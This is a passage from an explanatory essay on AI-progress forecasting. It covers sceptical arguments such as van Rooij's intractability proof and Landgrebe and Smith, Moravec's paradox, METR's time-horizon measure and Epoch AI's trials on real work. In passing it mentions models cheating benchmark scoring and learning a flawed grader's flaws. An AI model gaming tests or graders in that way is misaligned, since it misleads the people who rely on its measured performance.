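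This objection is correct about the adult brain, but it may support Kurzweil's conclusion. If a small set of starting instructions and a long process can produce a mind, engineers might need to write only the instructions. Training a language model is similar, because a fairly short program and a lot of text produce billions of weights that nobody designed. The comparison isn't exact, since a genome works only inside a living cell, which also carries information.

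Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied more directly that matching the brain doesn't require understanding it. He had in mind scanning and simulating the brain, which still hasn't worked even for a worm with 302 neurons. But his general point has held up well, because developers have built very capable systems without understanding the brain or, in much detail, the systems themselves.

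Rising difficulty also needn't stop progress if effort grows quickly enough. Skepticblog suggested, purely as an illustration, that each 1 per cent improvement might be ten times as hard as the last. Language models already get harder to improve at roughly this rate, because each 11 per cent cut in error takes ten times as much computation. A tenfold increase takes 1.4 years if computation grows fivefold a year, slightly less than a year if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and 3.3 years if growth slows to twofold a year. The pace of progress therefore depends as much on how fast the inputs grow as on how fast the difficulty rises.

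Computer chips are the standard example. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the management scholar Mukunda (2026) supports a modern version of the brake partly with research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density nevertheless kept doubling for decades, because companies kept hiring more researchers.

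Mukunda adds that people use intelligence first where feedback is fast and clear, so the remaining problems are those where it helps least. An experiment on a cancer treatment may take years however clever the experimenter is. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform medicine quickly, but not to think human-level AI is impossible, because human researchers have to wait for the same experiments.

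Allen and Greaves could still be right about 2045. They were broadly right about neuroscience, since nobody has yet understood or duplicated a human brain. Their mistake was to assume that building a mind from scratch would go just as slowly. AI Impacts notes that they gave too little evidence to judge this assumption, and that slow progress and a large amount of remaining work don't by themselves rule out success by a given date.

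### A proof that human behaviour is too hard to learn

In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists announced a proof that would support scepticism without relying on the historical record. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by learning from data. They give her perfect data and any learning method, including methods not yet invented.

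Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, a source of random pairs. Each pair consists of a situation s, written as a string of n zeros and ones, and a behaviour b that a person might show in it. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

probability that A(s) is human-like ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |Bₛ| is the number a person might show in situation s, and ε is a small margin. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like, guessing works 1 per cent of the time, and A has to do only slightly better. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, provided it shrinks no faster than an inverse power of n. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to succeed every time.

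Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this task is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. An intractable problem has no such method, and the time might grow like 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n³ is a million steps, which a chip performing 10¹⁵ steps a second finishes in a billionth of a second. But 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take the same chip about 40 million years.

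The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would also give a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The known problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin. They have to work out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara's work implies that this is intractable. The argument then runs:

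1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Give the method the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh strings, and repeat the whole process many times.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, no short program can.
5. Ingenia's method has therefore solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so there is no such method.

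Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI engineers might build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but will differ from people in an enormous number of situations. In a later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI.

### What the proof leaves standing

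The flaw is in the second step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D changes meaning during the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets it be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might therefore fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance.

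Guerzhoy shows how much the difference matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Real data are easier to learn than arbitrary data because they have structure. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and nearby points in a photograph tend to look alike. A learning method can also start with an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. The network that learned ImageNet had a bias suited to images. Evolution presumably gave children biases suited to learning from other people.

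One could try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that can't be learned from examples. People can encrypt a message with a secret random key, for instance, and no amount of data would let a machine predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this isn't a natural or interesting problem, and that learning will obviously fail if someone selects the training data to defeat it. A repair would need behaviour that is both unlearnable and important to human thought, and nobody has found any.

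The surviving result is that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce. This was already well known in the 1980s, and it depends on the widely believed but unproved assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. Whether a machine can feasibly learn human behaviour remains open, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it can.

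Even a sound proof would be about imitating people, whereas human-level AI needs only to match what people can achieve. A chess program that always plays better than a person would fail Ingenia's task because it doesn't behave like a person. Such results also have less bearing on practice than they seem to. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that they mostly describe fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a hard problem of this type, but delivery companies still routinely plan good routes.

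*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) points out a difficulty for the view that physical processes can't feasibly produce human-level language: physical processes on Earth did produce it. Either the problems thought to be hard have fast solutions, or something extraordinarily unlikely happened here. The second possibility isn't absurd, because observation selection means we could only find ourselves on a planet where it happened, however rare such planets are, but few sceptics would want their case to depend on it.

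### A world that never repeats itself

Landgrebe, an entrepreneur and AI researcher, and Smith, a philosopher, argue for impossibility on different grounds. They say that human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, which mathematics can describe only partially, and that a computer can only run mathematical models. Their formal argument uses the idea of an ergodic process, in which what happens to one case over a long time matches the average over many cases.

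They borrow an example of a process without this property from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a gambler's wealth by 0.9. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with $1,000 have about $131,500 on average, while a typical gambler has about $5. A gambler who knew only the average would badly misjudge their own likely result.

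Machine learning has a mathematical guarantee only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith think human life never meets this condition, so good results in training don't guarantee good performance later. They are right that there is no guarantee, but people don't have one either, and Landgrebe and Smith say the brain responds adequately to new situations without preparation. As materialists, they also think the brain is a physical system. So at least one physical system copes with a changing world without a complete model of it, and they haven't shown that a machine would need one.

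Critics have a stronger argument against simulating the brain particle by particle, because nobody could measure the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles. But leading AI developers aren't attempting such a simulation.

Their argument implies that machines won't be able to handle sequences of words and symbols missing from their training material. Researchers can test this prediction, as well as several claims about what present methods lack.

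### Missing ingredients

Many sceptics within AI research think that machines could match human thought, but that present methods lack something important. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made an influential case for this view in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which describes four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident. They treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, and they assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. They describe programs with words such as "understand" that may not apply. They also assume that intelligence is in the brain alone, when it may depend on having a body.

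Yann LeCun has a more specific complaint, that language models lack a world model. A world model lets a system plan by predicting how its actions will change the world. LeCun doubts that predicting text will produce a good one, and he has started a company to pursue an alternative. Pieraccini notes that some leading proponents of world models regard language models as a dead end. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He argued in a 2025 interview that language models imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He and others think human-level AI needs continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use.

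Guerzhoy interprets LeCun's argument as a claim about learning. A large enough neural network can represent almost any relationship between inputs and outputs, including a world model, but it may not learn one from a feasible amount of data. No one has proved whether it will, and the best evidence is how trained systems perform on unfamiliar problems.

The ARC-AGI tests, begun by the AI researcher François Chollet, are meant to measure this. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so a system has to explore, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. People could solve every game when the test appeared. The 2025 score below comes from *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet and colleagues, and the launch scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's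 *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The November results come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models at launch | Under 1% |
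| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

These results show that systems built on language models can form a model of an unfamiliar environment and plan within it, contrary to the claim that they can't, at least when the environment is small and on a screen. The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows that success still depends a good deal on the software around the model.

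Landgrebe and Smith warn that developers tune their systems to well-known tests, and that answers leak into training data. They cite an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems from a popular programming test. But some of those flaws made the test reject correct solutions, which would make scores too low.

An unsolved problem in mathematics avoids most of these difficulties, because there is no answer to leak. In September 2026, three years after OpenAI had described its models as good at grade-school maths, the company's agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, as Mukunda recounts, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with extensive help from AI, proved the same without an outside force, as the mathematician Terence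 Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). In October OpenAI's AI had solved half of another Millennium Prize problem by proving that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, also appeared in November, as did AI-written proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP. Scott Aaronson discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which is the best-known form of the assumption behind the proof by van Rooij and colleagues.

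The mathematical results refute the idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 that critics use for systems that merely stitch together fragments of their training text. They also refute the general form of Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about unfamiliar sequences, since a proof of an open conjecture can't have been in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics follows explicit rules and isn't a complex system in their sense. That answer would preserve their thesis about everyday life but require them to drop the broader prediction.

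Mitchell's warnings have held up better, probably because she criticised bad inferences rather than naming a task that machines would never do. Her warning about narrow success applies to mathematics too, since a system that proves great theorems may still be poor at ordinary office work. Her point about bodies looks weaker for abstract thought, now that systems without bodies do so much of it, but it may still hold for physical skills.

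The systems behind these results partly match what Sutton recommended. Developers train them to imitate people, but also use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Sutton, however, wanted to start again without language models, whereas developers added reinforcement learning to them. The method also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, and the systems still show large weaknesses in tests of open-ended work.

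Continual learning remains the best candidate for what present methods lack. A radiologist corrected by a colleague in the morning can read scans differently that afternoon. A released model's weights normally stay the same while it works, so it benefits from a correction only if someone retrains it or the correction is in the text it reads. Agents get around this by keeping notes, which was evidently enough for 88 hours of work on mathematics. Less than four days of work doesn't show whether notes can replace what an employee learns in a year.

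A forecaster who thinks present methods lack something essential still has to estimate how long developers will take to find it. Speech recognition took nearly thirty years and required a new technology, while leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent in eight months.

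## Which tasks are hard for machines, and how task difficulty is measured

In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet they still had large weaknesses in open-ended office work. Few people would have expected the proofs to come first. Most of us judge a task's difficulty by how hard we find it, and forecasters who judged difficulty for machines this way have often been wrong.

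### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests and draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for natural selection to refine how their brains do it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people aren't very good at it yet. Reasoning feels harder than seeing because we do it slowly and consciously, and we never notice the enormous amount of computation that seeing takes.

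Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second, while a person multiplying two large numbers on paper manages perhaps one step per second. A computer just fast enough to match the person's arithmetic could therefore be a billion times too slow to match the retina.

Moravec's paradox doesn't reliably predict the order in which machines learn tasks. Neural networks learned to classify photographs in 2012, long before they could do school mathematics, although the paradox implies that vision should be harder to reproduce because it evolved much earlier. One reason is that the internet held millions of photographs that people could label. Robots that handle objects have improved more slowly, partly because nobody had a comparable record of how people use their hands.

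### Three rankings of tasks

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, a 2003 paper by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, divided work into routine and non-routine tasks. Routine tasks, such as bookkeeping, were those a programmer could write out as explicit rules. Non-routine tasks, such as driving through city traffic or reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque, followed rules that nobody understood well enough to program. The distinction explained fairly well why computers had replaced many clerks but few managers. It became a poor guide to the future once machines could learn from examples, a development that also undid Dreyfus's argument about tacit knowledge. Computers now read handwriting well, and driverless taxis carry passengers through several American cities.

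Ten years later Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation. In a passage that Erdil quotes, they wrote that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. They therefore expected computers to do relatively well at problems that people can specify, meaning those with a measurable and easily checked standard of success. Erdil counts this as a failed prediction, because language models do many things that nobody wrote rules for. He seems right about the rules but a little harsh about the criteria for success, which have turned out to matter a great deal. Frey and Osborne also expected machine learning to reach many non-routine tasks. They did less well with creativity, which they listed among the main obstacles to automation. Less than a decade later, millions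 of people began using AI to write verse and make pictures.

In a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article, Andrew Ng included a table that paired inputs with outputs, such as a loan application with whether the applicant would repay. His rule of thumb was that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Both described supervised learning, then the leading method, in which a network learns from labelled pairs. Within a few years, developers were training networks on unlabelled text, and those networks could produce essays and working programs that would take a person hours.

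All of these rankings were accurate for the machines of their time, but they became outdated because researchers changed how machines learn. Nobody could have predicted that change by studying the tasks.

### Data and cheap checking

Erdil instead asks what a machine would need in order to learn a task. He expects AI to match people first on tasks where it has far more data than they do and evolution hasn't given people unusually good methods. A 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues had treated a need for scientific skill as a sign that a task would be hard for language models. In March 2025 Erdil argued the reverse, because evolution never prepared people for scientific reasoning as it did for seeing and moving. The mathematical results of 2026 strongly support his argument.

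A system can learn from records of what people have done or from its own attempts. In the second case, developers need a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and the time and money this takes largely determine how fast the system can improve. Suppose a system needs a million graded attempts to learn a skill. If a program can check an attempt in a second, 1,000 computers finish the grading in about 17 minutes. If an expert who earns $50 an hour needs ten minutes for each attempt, the grading costs about $8.3 million and takes 100 experts most of a year. If the only test is whether a company is still profitable five years later, no developer could collect a million grades, whatever its budget.

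AI improved so quickly at mathematics and programming in large part because answers in those fields are easy to check. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

How hard it is to check work can also vary a lot within one profession. A scientist can often check a calculation in minutes, but may wait years to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) lists choosing a research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is difficult to apply.

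People can make a task easier to check. Proofs became much easier to verify once mathematicians built proof checkers and translated enough mathematics into a form these programs could read. Developers can also use one model to grade another, though a model trained against a flawed grader tends to learn the flaws. So the amount of data and the ease of checking are probably a better guide to task difficulty over the next few years than over the next twenty, and a new way of training could also change this ranking.

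### Measuring difficulty in hours

Measuring a task by how long it takes a person, as Ng's rule did, is still useful. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses this approach in what is now the most widely cited measure of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50 per cent.

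The version of the test METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take a person a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one of the hardest, which takes people about 30 hours. They have to fix the controls of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows a curved path quickly even when its wheels slip.

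According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times tasks by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average, giving them the same instructions as the AI and asking them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher usually estimates how long it would take.

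Each AI model then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. It also looks for runs in which the model cheated the scoring. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 1 and the success rate is 50 per cent. Rearranging the equation gives the horizon for any success rate p:

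p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Suppose a model has h = 12 hours and b = 0.6. For 80 per cent success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.099, so the 80 per cent horizon is 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. On the same curve, the 95 per cent horizon is about five minutes and the 99 per cent horizon is about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them accurately. The curve falls slowly for longer tasks, so the model would still complete about a third of the tasks that take a person 40 hours.

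The horizon measures only the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to be how long an AI can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50 per cent success rate is an average, and the rate can vary widely from task to task. METR, which put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

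### From two seconds to a working week

The table shows how the 50 per cent horizon has grown. The figure for GPT-2 comes from Lee, those from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
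| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

An increase from two seconds to 12 hours over seven years is a little over 14 doublings, or about one every six months.

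The time horizon seems to be growing faster, though METR's estimate of the pace has changed along with its test. In March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The new test shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

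Part of that apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. The new test lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the line between them steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new test better overall, but the slope that forecasters extrapolate depends partly on which tasks METR happened to add.

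In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be above 40. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared within weeks, and by early March she had written that her forecast already felt much too conservative. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November METR found that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or about 40 hours, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That was near the top of the range Cotra thought likely, but METR had changed its tasks again by then, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

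### How firm the figures are

The most recent horizons are much less certain than the older ones, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the latest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

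In March 2026, METR corrected its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon from 14.5 hours to about 12. Its software had included a penalty that made the fitted curves slightly too flat, and a flatter curve tends to give a strong model a longer horizon. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

METR then tested how much its other choices mattered, and found that better performance on short tasks can lower a model's horizon. If Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. Under METR's curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and can double the 80 per cent horizons.

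The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The times for the tasks that look longest are more likely than others to be overestimates, so the highest horizons are probably too high. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30 per cent, although METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

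METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow is much more certain than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the time between doublings unchanged. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its harder tasks to faster people, for example, it would understate how long those tasks take relative to the easy ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

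A steady doubling time also doesn't show that ability is growing steadily, because some doublings may be harder than others. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no AI scale has the even units of a thermometer, so a small rise in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Hours of human time may also be uneven units of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

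Fithian's finding suggests that some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models came from passing through a range of task lengths where longer tasks were not much harder. It doesn't explain the growth since early 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes and difficulty was rising with length again. If anything, the finding makes this recent progress more impressive.

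### METR's November 2026 update

METR had been warning for most of the year that its test was becoming too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged version "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do most of it. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but these are expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for such work, since a lot of them would have to leave their jobs. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that other tests have the same problem, and that as AI improves, each new benchmark costs more to create than the last.

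On 20 November METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. It had also added more open-ended work of the kind that automating AI research would involve, Newsroom America reports. The horizon kept growing exponentially, but the models did much worse on the open-ended work. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

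The failed evaluations count less against AI if the same researchers would rarely find a human colleague's design useful. But the result fits the rest of the evidence, because nobody can check automatically whether an evaluation is worth running. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

Measurement has become harder for two reasons. Long tasks cost more to time, which METR can partly solve with money. They are also harder to grade, for the same reasons that companies struggle to judge their own employees. Lee points out that over weeks or months, goals may change as people work, and colleagues may disagree at the end about whether the work was good.

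### From a horizon to a job

Several timeline models use the horizon's growth as an input, but reaching a given length, such as a month or a year, may not mean that AI is human-level. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. The people it times are like new hires, who don't know the project, so a professional who does would probably finish sooner. Most of its tasks are also cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and a score that a program can calculate. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

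METR's tasks also come almost entirely from software and related fields, where data and automatic checks are plentiful. In other fields, METR has found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Moravec's paradox suggests one reason. Evolution prepared people to move furniture but not to program, so the time people take is a poor way to compare the difficulty of those tasks for machines, though it can rank one programming task against another.

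Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. His extrapolated 80 per cent horizon for the best models on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

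Naam's larger figures come from converting a general index of AI ability into horizons, so they don't show that METR's measurements were wrong. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to complete, which would lower the companies' figures. But even the smaller ratios are far bigger than the difference that METR's choice of curve makes, and they agree with METR's own findings on messy work. The horizon therefore probably greatly overstates what AI can do in an office today. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the trend would overstate the pace of progress as well, though four months at one company is a short record.

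Reliability matters more in a job than in a test, because each step may depend on the one before. If a project needs 20 steps and an AI has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each, it completes the project about 1 per cent of the time. But if someone can spot each failure and let the AI try each step up to three times, each step succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time and the whole project about 85 per cent. This assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of tasks near its horizon, though, and trying again would not have helped with those.

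Demanding that AI never fail would be unfair, since people fail too. Some of METR's contractors didn't finish their tasks, and on a few tasks none of them succeeded. ErnestScribbler calculates that counting people's failed attempts would raise the AI horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A fairer test of human-level ability would compare the success rates of AI and people on the same long tasks, but many more people would have to attempt them.

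No time horizon is equivalent to a job. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, a radiologist who reads scans all year is mostly repeating a short task, and an AI with a one-hour horizon might do it well if it were reliable enough. But the radiologist also spends years learning which surgeons need a phone call and which scanners produce misleading images. METR couldn't give that work a length, because it has no set end and nobody scores it.

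## Whether judgement is harder to reproduce than skill at set tasks

Judgement means deciding what matters, what counts as good and what to do next when nobody has specified the goal or the test of success. A radiologist uses it when they stop reading scans to phone a surgeon because one doubtful finding seems more important than the scans still waiting. No rule tells them to do this, and nobody will grade the decision. A sceptic can accept that machines solve famous problems in mathematics and still doubt that they can decide which problems are worth solving.

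### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb separated judgement from prediction in their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*. They define prediction as using available information to fill in missing information, such as whether a shadow on a scan is cancer. Judgement is working out how good or bad each possible result of a decision would be. They argued that judgement becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper, because people use the two together.

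Suppose a machine gives a probability p that a patient has cancer. Missing a cancer does harm M, and an unnecessary biopsy does harm B. A doctor who wants to do the least harm on average orders a biopsy when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means when

p > B/(B + M)

A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy will order a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. A doctor who thinks it is ten times as bad will order one only when the probability is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If a machine estimates the probability at 5 per cent, the first doctor will order a biopsy and the second won't. A more accurate machine wouldn't settle their disagreement about how much worse a missed cancer is.

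Judgement of this kind is easy to automate once someone has stated the ratio, since a computer can apply it to every scan. Automating it is much harder when people find out what they care about only by looking at the case. The usual meaning of judgement is also broader than the economists' and includes choosing what to work on and noticing that a plan has gone wrong.

Work that needs judgement also tends to take a long time, so a machine that fails at it may be failing only because the work is long. If so, judgement isn't a separate obstacle, and the growth of the time horizon already measures progress on it. To find out, researchers need to compare tasks that take people equally long but differ in whether the criteria for success are stated. An even better test would be to grade the same piece of work twice, once with an automatic test and once by someone who would have to use it.

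### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

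An October round of Epoch's tests used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The score was the share of Epoch's requirements for an employee that the model met, and 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean a model is 65 per cent of the way to automation, because it may have met only the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

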